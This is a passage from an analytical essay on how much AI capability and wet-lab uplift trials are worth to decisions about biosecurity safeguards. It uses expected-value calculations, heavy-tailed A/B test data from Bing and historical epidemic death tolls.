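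The package prevents a fifth of a $1 trillion loss, so its yearly benefit is $200 billion times the risk, or $600 million at 0.3%. If it costs $1 billion a year, the indifference point is 0.5%, which is inside the range that the results can reach. Without the trial, the government would not adopt the package. After a result that raised the risk to 0.7%, the package would be worth $1.4 billion, a net gain of $400 million. At 1.3% it would be worth $2.6 billion, a net gain of $1.6 billion. The trial is therefore worth

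(9% × $400 million) + (5% × $1.6 billion) = $116 million

If the package cost only $200 million, the indifference point would be 0.1%, and the government would adopt the package without the trial. Even after the most reassuring result, the package would be worth $400 million, twice its cost. No result would change the decision, so the trial would be worth nothing.

| Yearly cost of package | Indifference point | Choice without the trial | Results that would change it | Value of the trial |
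|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.1% | Adopt | None | 0 |
| $500 million | 0.25% | Adopt | The real one | $86 million |
| $600 million | 0.3% | Either | Depends on the choice | $172 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | Don't adopt | 25% or 50% succeed | $116 million |
| $2 billion | 1% | Don't adopt | 50% succeed | $30 million |
| $4 billion | 2% | Don't adopt | None | 0 |

The value peaks where the starting estimate equals the indifference point, as in the yes-or-no example. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026), so on these assumptions it was worth more than it cost for any package in the middle four rows. For a developer that adds safeguards whenever it is in doubt, as Anthropic does for its frontier models, the indifference point is below the range, and the trial's result could not have led the developer to remove them.

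A fall in estimated risk from 0.3% to 0.2% matters only to decisions with an indifference point between those two figures, which here means packages costing $400 million to $600 million. For the 30 forecasters who kept their estimates, the trial could not change any decision of this kind. That doesn't mean the trial was a poor use of money, because its value before anyone knew the result also depended on the alarming results it might have produced.

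The same trial would also have been worth nothing to many people on the panel, because no result would have changed their decision on the $1 billion package. If each result multiplied everyone's estimate by the same factor as the government's, a person who started at 1% would end at 0.67% or higher and always adopt the package, while a person who started at 0.005% would end at 0.02% or lower and never adopt it. The trial would be useful only to someone who started fairly close to 0.5%.

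The assumption that the package prevents a fixed fifth of outbreaks is crude, since protections on AI models should prevent more of the risk when AI is responsible for more of it. In an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With measures against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, a reduction of about two-thirds. If the $1 billion package prevented that large a share of the risk after an alarming result, the trial would be worth more to a government considering it.

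### Errors in both directions

That earlier study complicates the lesson that people overestimate AI. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments.

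Most participants thought no AI model would reach this result on the written test until after 2030. The institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

Forecasters therefore underestimated how quickly models would gain knowledge and overestimated how much that knowledge would help a novice in a laboratory. Someone who learned from the written test that AI forecasts run too low, and raised every other forecast to compensate, would have missed the trial's result by even more. The two results suggest that forecasters wrongly assumed a high score on a written test would translate into practical help.

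Forecasts about software have also been too low. Forecasters often use a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

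The earlier study also gives a reason to doubt the imagined updates in the later one. People may change their risk estimates less when a result arrives than they predict beforehand. Experts in the earlier study expected to put the risk at 1.5% once a model matched the virologists. A model had done so before the institute ran its survey about the trial, yet the median estimate in that survey was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the panels differed and the question assumed the test would happen in early 2026.

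If so, the trial's value was lower than the table suggests. Suppose the two alarming results would raise the government's risk estimate only half as much, to 0.5% and 0.8%, and the chance of the more extreme one is still 5%. For the $1 billion package, a result that raises the estimate to exactly 0.5% adds no value, and the trial's value falls from $116 million to $30 million.

### What the wait cost

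Hong and colleagues published their results on February 18, 2026, 7.8 months after the first laboratory session and almost six months after the last. According to METR, four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. Participants could use new releases from the three companies, but they got access to GPT-5 only on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore mainly measured models that were already old when the results appeared.

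*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate, which is that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the time horizon doubles 2.2 times in the 7.8 months between the first session and publication, growing by a factor of 4.5.

This rate comes largely from software tasks, and nobody has measured a doubling time for help in a laboratory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check. The rate is also from late 2026. Cotra describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At a doubling time of seven months, the factor would be 2.2.

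Suppose the real result lowers the government's estimate by 0.1 percentage points for the models in the trial, and that this reduction halves with each doubling because the trial provides less evidence about newer models. A result in August, on the last day of laboratory work, would have lowered the estimate to 0.23%. By publication in February, it could lower the estimate only to 0.28%. The $500 million package has an indifference point of 0.25%, so the government could have dropped it in August but not in February. At the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the February estimate would be 0.254%, still just too high to drop the package.

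An alarming result would have stayed informative for longer, because if novices could do dangerous work with the models of mid-2025, they could presumably do it with later and better ones. For the $1 billion package, all of the trial's value comes from alarming results, so the main cost of a delay is going without the package in the meantime. At $116 million a year, a delay of 7.8 months costs about $75 million. Delay therefore reduces a test's value most when a developer runs it in the hope of justifying fewer safeguards.

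This calculation assumes that the government can still act when the result arrives, a condition METR's post also states explicitly. A company that serves a model from its own computers can strengthen the safeguards later, so a few months at higher risk may be tolerable. A company that has published a model's weights can't take them back, so a trial that finishes after release has no value for this decision about that model. Developers also need time to build safeguards. If the government had to wait another six months for them, the delay would cost a further $58 million, which is an argument for developing safeguards before a trial shows that they are necessary.

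The post proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the quick tests that developers run on each model. If each trial took as long to publish as this one, the newest available result would be between 7.8 and 13.8 months old, counting from the first session, with an average of 10.8. Starting a trial every three months would reduce the average only to 9.3 months. Keeping the six-month schedule but publishing one month after the laboratory work ended would reduce it to 5.9. The developers whose staff helped to design the trial may have learned the result early, but outside decision-makers had to wait for publication.

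Repeat trials should be easier than the original, which took a team of four more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so testing another model with participants already recruited adds little to it. One variant in the post is a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models come out. Later trials also have a baseline from the 2025 trial, in which about 7% of novices completed the tasks with the internet alone.

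Whether a repeat is worth running depends on how likely it is to give a different result. After learning the 2025 outcome, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the 2025 result will go out of date slowly and a repeat will add little.

Newer evidence counts against that view. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice at important points, and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were therefore caused by the models' wrong advice, and a new trial could find more uplift.

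If a repeat trial cost $1.9 million, as the first did, even slight doubt about the result would justify it. For the $1 billion package, a 25% success rate in the model group would mean a net gain of $400 million, so the repeat is worth its cost if the chance of that result is above about 1 in 210.

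## Rare extreme results in Bing's product experiments

For the more expensive packages of protections, all of the wet-lab trial's value came from alarming results that the forecasters thought unlikely. The value such results add to a test depends on the tails of the prior, the parts of the distribution far from the best guess. The earlier calculations for capability scores used a bell curve, which assigns almost no probability to very large surprises. Microsoft has run thousands of similar experiments on its search engine, Bing, enough to estimate how common large surprises are in at least one field.

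### What Bing's tests found

In an A/B test, a company shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who see the current version. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 1,466 tests of changes to Bing. The average test involved 19 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. A 1% improvement in this rate is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

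Most changes did very little. The middle half of the measured effects spanned 0.036%, about what measurement error would produce if no change had any effect. But the largest measured gain was 1.525%, 24 standard deviations above the average.

An extreme measurement can be luck, so Azevedo and colleagues estimated the distribution of the true effects. They treated each result as a true effect plus a normal error of known size, and assumed that the true effects followed a Student t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has adjustable tails. Far from the center, the chance of an effect larger than x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the tail coefficient, also called the degrees of freedom. Doubling x cuts that chance to an eighth when α is 3, but only to a half when α is 1. When α is below 2, the standard deviation is infinite. An α of 1.15 fitted Bing's results best. A later overview,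 *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), uses 1.31 and cites evidence of heavy tails at Facebook and eBay too.

A few ideas therefore produced most of the benefit. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains, according to a later version of the study as quoted in *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter.

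The estimate has weaknesses. Technical faults can produce false outliers, and although the researchers discarded every experiment that showed signs of a fault, some faulty ones may have remained. The fitted distribution is also symmetric, although the largest measured gain was seven times the largest measured loss. The tails also depended on the measure used. Three other short-term measures had coefficients between 0.8 and 1.3, while two measures of long-term engagement, which product changes rarely affect much, had coefficients of about 4.

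### Why small tests find large effects

A Bing test has a standard error of about 0.022% with 20 million users and about 0.1% with 1 million. Even the smaller test would easily detect a 1% improvement in the success rate, which is about ten standard errors. A 0.02% improvement would be undetectable in the smaller test and hard to distinguish from luck even in the larger one. Extra users therefore mostly help to find small improvements, which contribute little if most of the gains come from a few large ones.

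Azevedo and colleagues turned this into a theorem about test size, and explain it with a rough calculation. Suppose a company adopts a change only if it looks at least five standard errors better than the current version. The company will then almost certainly find every change whose true effect is above seven standard errors. A test with n users has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual users vary, so the gain from these changes is proportional to

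∫ x × x^−(α+1) dx, taken from 7σ/√n upward

which is proportional to n^((α−1)/2)

Doubling a small test more than doubles its value if α is above 3, because the exponent is then above 1, and less than doubles it if α is below 3. The theorem covers ideas that the company expects to be slightly harmful and would not adopt without a test. The company should test only some of these ideas if α is above 3 and few users are available, but all of them if α is below 3, even if each test is small. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), the published version, describes the choice as depending on whether most gains come from typical innovations or from rare, unpredictable successes.

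With Bing's coefficient of 1.15, the rough calculation implies that a test with a twentieth of the users would keep about 80% of the value. The full calculation in the 2018 version gives 75% for a test with 1 million users instead of 20 million. Bing could therefore gain by spreading its users over more ideas. According to the later version, testing 20% more ideas of the same quality with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 17%. Some teams could find the extra ideas among those they already reject. In one area of Bing, about a fifth of ideas failed a preliminary screen by human raters, and this screen seemed to predict the A/B results poorly.

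A company can have good reason to run many small tests even if its test results have thin tails. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, fitted normal distributions to past experiments at Netflix. If testing had no fixed cost, Netflix should have run several orders of magnitude more tests, each much smaller. With a normal prior there is a most efficient test size, and Netflix's tests were far larger than that. The advice to concentrate on a few ideas applies only when a company has too few users to test every idea at that size.

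### From test size to distance from the line

The theorem gives the best size for a test, but it doesn't show how the test's value changes as the best guess moves away from the decision threshold. The overview connects the theorem to that question because it covers changes that cost something to adopt. Such a change is worth adopting only if its benefit exceeds its cost, so a higher cost moves the threshold further from the best guess.

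Azevedo and colleagues calculate that if adopting a change costs as much as a 0.01% improvement is worth, Bing should adopt changes whose measured effects are at least 2.39 standard errors above zero. If adoption costs five times as much, the threshold rises only to 3.61. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as Bing's data would set the thresholds at 1.2 and 5.7 instead. Someone using that prior would believe too many modest results and dismiss some large real ones. In simulated experiments, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) also found that estimates based on a normal prior got worse as the tails of the true effects got heavier.

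To find the effect on a test's value, return to the capability score, where a mistake causes one unit of loss for each point between the true score and the line. The value of perfect information is the area under the prior's upper tail beyond the line:

value of perfect information = ∫ P(true score is more than x above the best guess) dx, taken from the distance D upward

If the probability in this formula falls as x^−α, a perfect test's value falls with distance D as D^−(α−1). With α = 3, doubling a long distance cuts the value by about three quarters. With Bing's α of 1.31, it would cut the value by only about a fifth. With a normal prior, the value falls faster than any power of the distance.

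A Student t prior with 3 degrees of freedom is a moderate case, much less extreme than Bing's and exactly on the theorem's dividing line. It also has a finite standard deviation, so it can be compared with a normal prior that has the same one. Measured in standard deviations, its density is 2/[π(1 + z²)²], and the formula gives

value = s × [1 − d × arctan(1/d)]/π

where s is the standard deviation, d = D/s and the angle is in radians. The table uses s = 1 and repeats the normal values from the earlier calculation.

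| Distance to the line, in standard deviations | Normal prior | Student t prior | Student t value as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.318 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 0.023 | 7.3% |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 0.011 | 3.5% |

A perfect test is still worth most when the best guess is at the decision threshold, though heavy tails make that peak value slightly lower. Until the best guess is about 1.3 standard deviations from the threshold, the test is worth less with the t prior than with the normal prior, because the t prior puts more probability close to the best guess. Beyond that distance, the test is worth more with the t prior. At three standard deviations, it keeps 3.5% of its peak value with the t prior, compared with 0.1% with the normal prior.

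This difference depends on both the chance that the true score is above the line and how far above it the score would be on average. When the line is two standard deviations away, the chance is slightly lower with the t prior (2.0%) than with the normal one (2.3%), but the average distance above the line is 1.14 standard deviations rather than 0.37. At three standard deviations, the chance is about five times as high with the t prior and the average distance is almost six times as long, so the test is 29 times as valuable.

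This result depends on the loss growing with the distance past the line. If every model above the line caused the same loss, only the chance of crossing would count, and the test would be worth five times as much rather than 29. (If harm grows faster than the score, extreme results count for even more.)

The result also depends on giving the two priors the same standard deviation. A tester may be better at judging the middle of a distribution than its standard deviation, which extreme cases strongly affect. If the priors instead place the middle half of possible scores in the same range, a perfect test three points from the line is worth about 0.036 with the t prior, more than three times the value in the table.

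Heavier tails also make stakes more important in choosing what to test. With the t prior, a domain three standard deviations from its threshold would need stakes 29 times as high, rather than more than 1,000 times, to justify as much testing as a domain on its threshold.

### Cheap tests of distant capabilities

The value of a perfect test is only an upper limit on the value of a real one, so the case for cheap tests needs a calculation that includes measurement error. This example uses the capability test made up of separate tasks, each with an error six times the prior's standard deviation, and assumes the best guess is three standard deviations below the decision threshold.

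| Number of tasks | Normal prior | Student t prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | less than 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | less than 0.000001 | 0.004 |
| 36 | 0.000002 | 0.008 |
| No limit | 0.0004 | 0.011 |

With the t prior, nine tasks provide more than a third of the value of perfect information, and 36 provide about three-quarters. With the normal prior, 36 tasks provide less than 1%, because the tester hardly ever sees a result strong enough to change the decision. If 36 tasks give a score six points above the best guess, and so three above the line, a tester with the normal prior raises the estimate by only three points, just enough to reach the line. A tester with the t prior raises it by 5.2 points, because a real jump is a much more likely explanation than a six-point error.

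Heavy tails can also reverse the earlier advice to concentrate on a few domains. An evaluator might have 72 tasks to divide among eight domains, each three standard deviations from its threshold. With the t prior, nine tasks in each domain are worth about 0.033 in total, while 36 tasks in each of two domains are worth 0.016 in total. Even an unlimited number of tasks in one domain would be worth only 0.011.

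Testing should still start with close calls. When one domain is on its threshold, the first 72 tasks add more value there than in a domain three standard deviations from its threshold. But each further task adds less as the close call becomes better understood. After about 100 tasks, the next nine there add about 0.003, while the first nine in the distant domain would add 0.004. With a normal prior, testing the distant domain would add almost nothing, however little was gained from further tests of the close call.

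The price of a test also matters more when the prior has heavy tails. If a perfect test costs 0.01 units, a tester with a normal prior should buy it within 1.9 standard deviations of the threshold, and a tester with the t prior within 3.2. Cutting the price to 0.001 extends the range to only 2.7 standard deviations for the normal prior, compared with about 10 for the t prior. If capability can jump, developers should therefore keep some cheap tests running in domains where they expect to find nothing, and save the expensive tests for cases near the threshold and for surprising results from the cheap ones.

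### Evidence that capabilities can jump

The best evidence would be a long record of predictions made before tests, each with a best guess and a standard deviation. If the stated standard deviations are right, the t prior and the normal prior both imply that 4% to 5% of results will be more than two standard deviations from the best guess. But a result more than four standard deviations away should occur about once in 160 tests with the t prior and once in 16,000 with the normal prior. In 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result is 46% with the t prior and 0.6% with the normal prior.

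Overconfidence can look like heavy tails. A tester with a normal prior who states half the correct standard deviation will see results more than four stated standard deviations from the best guess in almost 5% of tests. But about 32% of results will be more than two stated standard deviations away, whereas heavy tails produce a few enormous surprises without many moderate ones. OpenAI's o3 matched expert virologists on a written test years before most forecasters expected it to, which is consistent with either explanation.

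Researchers would also have to repeat a test with new tasks before counting an outlier. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI suspected with Astra, or the scoring may be faulty. Researchers should also avoid pooling predictions that testers could tell apart, because if scores are volatile in one domain and stable in another, the combined record will have heavy tails even if each domain follows a bell curve.

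Bing had a large supply of comparable ideas, which engineers found hard to rank in advance. An AI developer has a few models, often closely related, and if capabilities improve smoothly, its last model is a good guide to the next. The developer's prior may then have thin tails, in which case a domain far from the decision threshold is safe to leave untested for a while. Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimate even to newer software products, and advise people in other fields to measure the tails of their own distributions.

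A developer might find heavy tails on one measure of a capability and thin tails on another, as the difference between Bing's short-term and long-term measures suggests. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it can't have an infinite tail, and the value of information from very small tests can again start near zero. A measure of real-world ability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, has no such limit.

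A small test also has to be able to detect the jump. Bing's measurements were noisy but correct on average, so a large effect would show up in any reasonably sized sample of users. But a capability test with poor prompting can understate what a model can do, however many tasks it includes. A test can also miss a dangerous skill if the skill is narrow. A model that suddenly became very good at designing toxins might still get ordinary scores on nine virology questions. Hard tasks that only a dangerous model could complete are therefore suitable for testing distant capabilities too, provided the tasks closely match the feared ability.

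## Epidemics and harms dominated by the worst outcomes

The effects measured in Bing's experiments had a heavy tail. The harm from an AI model can also have a heavy tail, even when the developer knows fairly well what the model can do. The wet-lab calculation left this out by assuming that every large outbreak causes $1 trillion of harm. The harm from real epidemics varies widely, which affects both when safeguards are worthwhile and how much a test is worth.

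### The average epidemic

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death toll estimates for 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, 64 times as high. By these estimates, the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu caused about 74% of all the deaths. Without the Black Death, the average would be 3.0 million.

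Cirillo and Taleb fitted a power law to the death tolls of the largest epidemics. Their estimate, 1/α = 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, gives a tail coefficient α of about 0.62, roughly half the value for Bing's experiments. When α is below 1, a power law has an infinite average. The true average must be finite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity. They fitted the power law on that scale and converted the result back, which raised the average death toll for all 72 epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

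In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) found a similar tail in 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They estimated an α of 0.71 for intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. At recent rates of disease emergence, they expect an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 flu about once in 400 years, and one at least as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59 years. The 1918 flu was 17 times as intense as COVID-19, but epidemics at least that intense are only about seven times as rare, so the worse events add more to the long-run average.

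Such estimates depend on extrapolation. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues put the average wait for a pandemic that kills most of humanity at less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic, if it lasted a year, would be nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most extreme event in their record. They left out epidemics after 1945 and those that vaccines or treatments ended, so their estimates for extreme epidemics describe diseases that medicine did little to stop.

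Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalyzed the 72 epidemics and disputed the power law. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fitted them equally well and has a finite average. A true power law would also give a steady α, but the estimate rose as Corral restricted the data to larger epidemics, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000, and eventually passed 1. The power law was adequate for the 21 largest epidemics, but simulated lognormal data often produced the same result, so 72 epidemics are too few to settle the question. The record is also incomplete. It has only one epidemic between 737 and 1485, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics listed by Corral that each killed more than 10,000 people.

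A finite average can still be very large. With Corral's fitted parameters, the average epidemic would kill about 26 million people. More than half of that average comes from epidemics that would kill more people than are alive, and capping deaths at 7.7 billion lowers it to roughly 14 million. The capped average is still twice Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, although Corral's distribution has the thinner tail in the mathematical sense.

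Suppose that safeguards cost $1 billion a year and would prevent any epidemic that an AI model might cause. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, values each death at $8.75 million, a US government figure. If an epidemic would kill 4.9 million people on average, the safeguards are worthwhile once the yearly chance of one exceeds 1 in 43,000. If the average is 14 million, that threshold falls to about 1 in 120,000. Someone who used the median of 76,000 deaths would wait until the chance reached 1 in 665. Choosing between the plausible averages therefore changes the break-even chance by a factor of about three, while using the median raises it by a factor of more than 60.

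### Lognormal harm

The same effect appears in a simple model of a safeguard decision. Suppose safeguards cost C and would remove a harm H that follows a lognormal distribution. The standard deviation of its logarithm, σ, is 2, so the harm has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 7.4 of the median.

Uncertainty on this scale is realistic. Righetti simulated the yearly deaths from epidemics that individuals or very small groups might deliberately cause. For a future in which AI has crossed two capability thresholds, the median was 14,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. A lognormal distribution with that median and a range of the same width has a σ of about 1.7. Its average is about 58,000, four times the median, which Righetti reports as the headline estimate. A decision-maker who wants to minimize expected losses should use the average.

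For a lognormal harm,

expected harm = median × exp(σ²/2)

With σ = 2, the expected harm is 7.4 times the median. The developer is indifferent when expected harm equals C, the cost of the safeguards, so the median harm at that point is only 13.5% of C. There is an 84% chance that the harm would be less than C, and the developer would probably regard the model as harmless, but the remaining cases are bad enough to make safeguards worth their cost on average. With σ = 0.5, the median at the indifference point is 88% of C, so a model has to look much more dangerous before safeguards are worthwhile.

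Without a test, the developer loses the smaller of C and the expected harm. If it knew H exactly, it would lose the smaller of C and H each time. Writing k for expected harm divided by C, the value of perfect information is

for k up to 1: C × [k × Φ(d) − Φ(d − σ)], with d = (ln k)/σ + σ/2

for k above 1: the same expression minus C × (k − 1)

Φ has the same meaning as in the capability-score model. At the indifference point the formula reduces to C × [2Φ(σ/2) − 1].

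| Expected harm | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of C | less than 0.000001C | 0.001C | 0.028C |
| C | 0.20C | 0.38C | 0.68C |
| 10 times C | less than 0.000001C | 0.010C | 0.28C |
| 100 times C | practically zero | less than 0.00001C | 0.048C |

The value still peaks at the indifference point, but with σ = 2 the peak is very broad. If perfect information cost 0.1C, it would be worth buying whenever expected harm was between 0.23C and 45C. With σ = 0.5, the range would be 0.81C to 1.33C.

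Perfect information is worth ten times as much when expected harm is 10C as when it is a tenth of C. In the first case the developer would add safeguards, but there is a 44% chance that the harm is really less than C and the safeguards could come off. In the second, the developer would go without safeguards, and there is only a 1.6% chance that this is a mistake. (The comparison holds the cost of safeguards fixed. If the harm is fixed and the cost varies, perfect information is worth more, in absolute terms, when safeguards are too expensive to add without it.)

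### When expected harm is infinite

Suppose that the harm follows a power law with an α of 0.62, with no upper limit and a minimum of 0.1C. Expected harm is infinite, so there is no indifference point. A developer that minimizes expected losses will use safeguards however much they cost. Perfect information is still worth 0.53C, because there is a 76% chance that the harm is less than C. As in the yes-or-no example, the information can never be worth more than the safeguards cost.

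A real test is much less useful here. It can change the decision only if some result would bring expected harm below C. Halving the probability of every very large harm wouldn't be enough, because expected harm would still be infinite. The result would have to rule out the most extreme harms, or at least indicate that their probability falls much faster as their size increases. A test that can't do this is worth nothing for this decision, however accurate it is about ordinary cases.

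The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that something like this can happen without anyone assuming a power law. He asks how much consumption society should give up today for one guaranteed unit in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor the future might be, because an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. With the relative risk aversion of 2 that he uses, an extra unit is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved.

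Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve whose standard deviation has to be estimated from a finite number of observations. Once people allow for the uncertainty in that estimate, their forecast follows a Student t distribution, whose tails are power laws. The probability of a disaster then falls as a power of its size on the logarithmic scale, while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the expected value of an extra future unit is infinite. More data make the tails thinner, but the expected value stays infinite for any finite amount of data.

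Weitzman sets a floor under consumption to keep the answer finite, and links it to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If that value, per person, is 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1%. The "dismal theorem" is that, for any finite amount of data, the expected value of a unit of future consumption grows without limit as this value rises and the floor falls toward zero.

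As a rough example, suppose the forecast is centered on today's consumption and follows a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1 in log terms, which is very wide. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% of today's consumption makes reaching it about six times less likely but makes an extra unit there 100 times as valuable, so the contribution of these worst cases rises about 17-fold. With a normal distribution of the same scale, reaching the lower floor is about 800,000 times less likely than reaching the higher one, so the contribution falls by a factor of about 8,000.

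William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) sets out several ways to bound the loss, such as rejecting the assumption that the loss in welfare is unlimited as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were one in 10 to the millionth power. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

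Nordhaus also looks for limits in the evidence. Ice-core records suggest that a doubling of carbon dioxide can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would rule out the extreme temperatures. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for all large falls and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. For the expected value of an extra unit to be infinite, risk aversion would have to be at least as large as this exponent. (Nordhaus says an exponent of 3 would require a risk aversion of at least 4, but the correct minimum is 3. He confuses the exponent of the tail probability with that of the density.) Weitzman's risk aversion of 2 is below both estimates, but the lower one has a standard error of 0.75, so the evidence against an infinite value is weaker than Nordhaus suggests.

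Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answers that a bound on temperature would limit the damage only to something like the value of civilization. Economists know little about damage at high temperatures, and equally plausible formulas for it lead to very different policies. Weitzman had already accepted that any bound removes the infinity, but worries that the answer then depends on a bound nobody can justify. The philosopher Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about evidence or theory than about which possibilities should count in political decisions.

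For a safeguard decision, the infinite expected harm matters less than whether the choice of cap on harm changes what the developer should do. With an α of 0.62, a cap ten times as high multiplies expected harm by about 2.4. If expected harm is 20C under the lowest plausible cap, the developer should use safeguards under any higher one. But if it is 0.5C under one plausible cap and 1.2C under another ten times as high, the decision depends on which cap is right. A study of how bad the worst case could be might then be worth more than another test of the model. Weitzman also notes that a heavy tail matters less when only a small part of someone's wealth is at risk. Similarly, bankruptcy limits a company's own losses but not the losses of the people an epidemic would harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will want safeguards less often than society should.

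### Safeguards that remove only part of the harm

Nordhaus's most relevant objection is that the dismal theorem leaves out policy. A very bad outcome matters to a choice only if the choice can change it. If no available policy can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they are irrelevant to how much to spend on asteroid defense, even if they make up most of the expected loss.

The lognormal example assumed that safeguards prevent all of the harm. The calculation hardly changes if they prevent only a fixed share. Safeguards that prevent one-fifth of the harm are worthwhile when expected harm exceeds 5C, and perfect information is still worth 0.68C at that threshold. The worst outcomes matter as much as before because the safeguards prevent one-fifth of their harm too.

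The results change if safeguards work only up to a certain scale. Suppose they prevent the first 5C of any harm and nothing beyond it, perhaps because they slow an outbreak but can't stop a very severe one. With σ = 2 and an expected harm of C, these safeguards would prevent only 0.60C on average, so the developer should go without them. The indifference point rises to an expected harm of about 2.2C, where perfect information is worth 0.55C.

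The cap also makes the expected benefit of safeguards finite. In the power-law example, safeguards that prevent at most 5C of harm would prevent almost exactly C on average. The developer is therefore nearly indifferent about adding them, even though the expected harm is infinite either way. An imperfect test can be useful again, because even a modest change in the probabilities can change the decision.

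Other protections might work only against the worst outcomes. In the lognormal example with an expected harm of C, harm beyond the first 5C accounts for 40% of the expected harm, although the chance of exceeding 5C is only 3.6%. A protection that removed just this excess would be worth up to 0.40C. Its value would depend almost entirely on the tail, the part of the distribution developers know least about.

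The value of a package of safeguards depends on which harms it would stop, as well as how many. A developer that assumes its safeguards prevent the same share of every kind of harm may overestimate their value if determined or expert attackers, who could do the most damage, are also the most likely to get past them.

### Whether a capability test can reveal the tail

The value of 0.28C at an expected harm of 10C was for perfect information about the harm itself. A capability test provides information only about the model, but the number of people an epidemic would kill also depends on the disease, the public response and luck.

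Suppose the logarithm of the harm is the sum of two independent parts. One depends on the model's capability and has a standard deviation of 1. The other depends on everything else and has a standard deviation of 1.73, so the sum again has a standard deviation of 2. After a perfect capability test, the developer would know the first part and average over the second, so the column for σ = 1 gives the test's value. At the indifference point the test is worth 0.38C instead of 0.68C. When expected harm is 10C, it is worth 0.010C instead of 0.28C, a fall of more than 95%.

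The part of the tail that the test can't measure raises expected harm, which gives the developer a reason to protect even models that look harmless, but it doesn't make the test more valuable. Heavy-tailed harm keeps capability tests valuable far from the indifference point only to the extent that differences in capability cause the heavy tail.

Righetti's model shows how this can vary between capabilities. Crossing the first two thresholds, which concern laboratory skills and planning, raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05% but leaves the deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million. A developer testing for these capabilities would therefore learn about the frequency of epidemics but not their severity. If the average severity were infinite, no such test could justify removing safeguards that prevent all of the harm, because expected deaths would be infinite at either probability.

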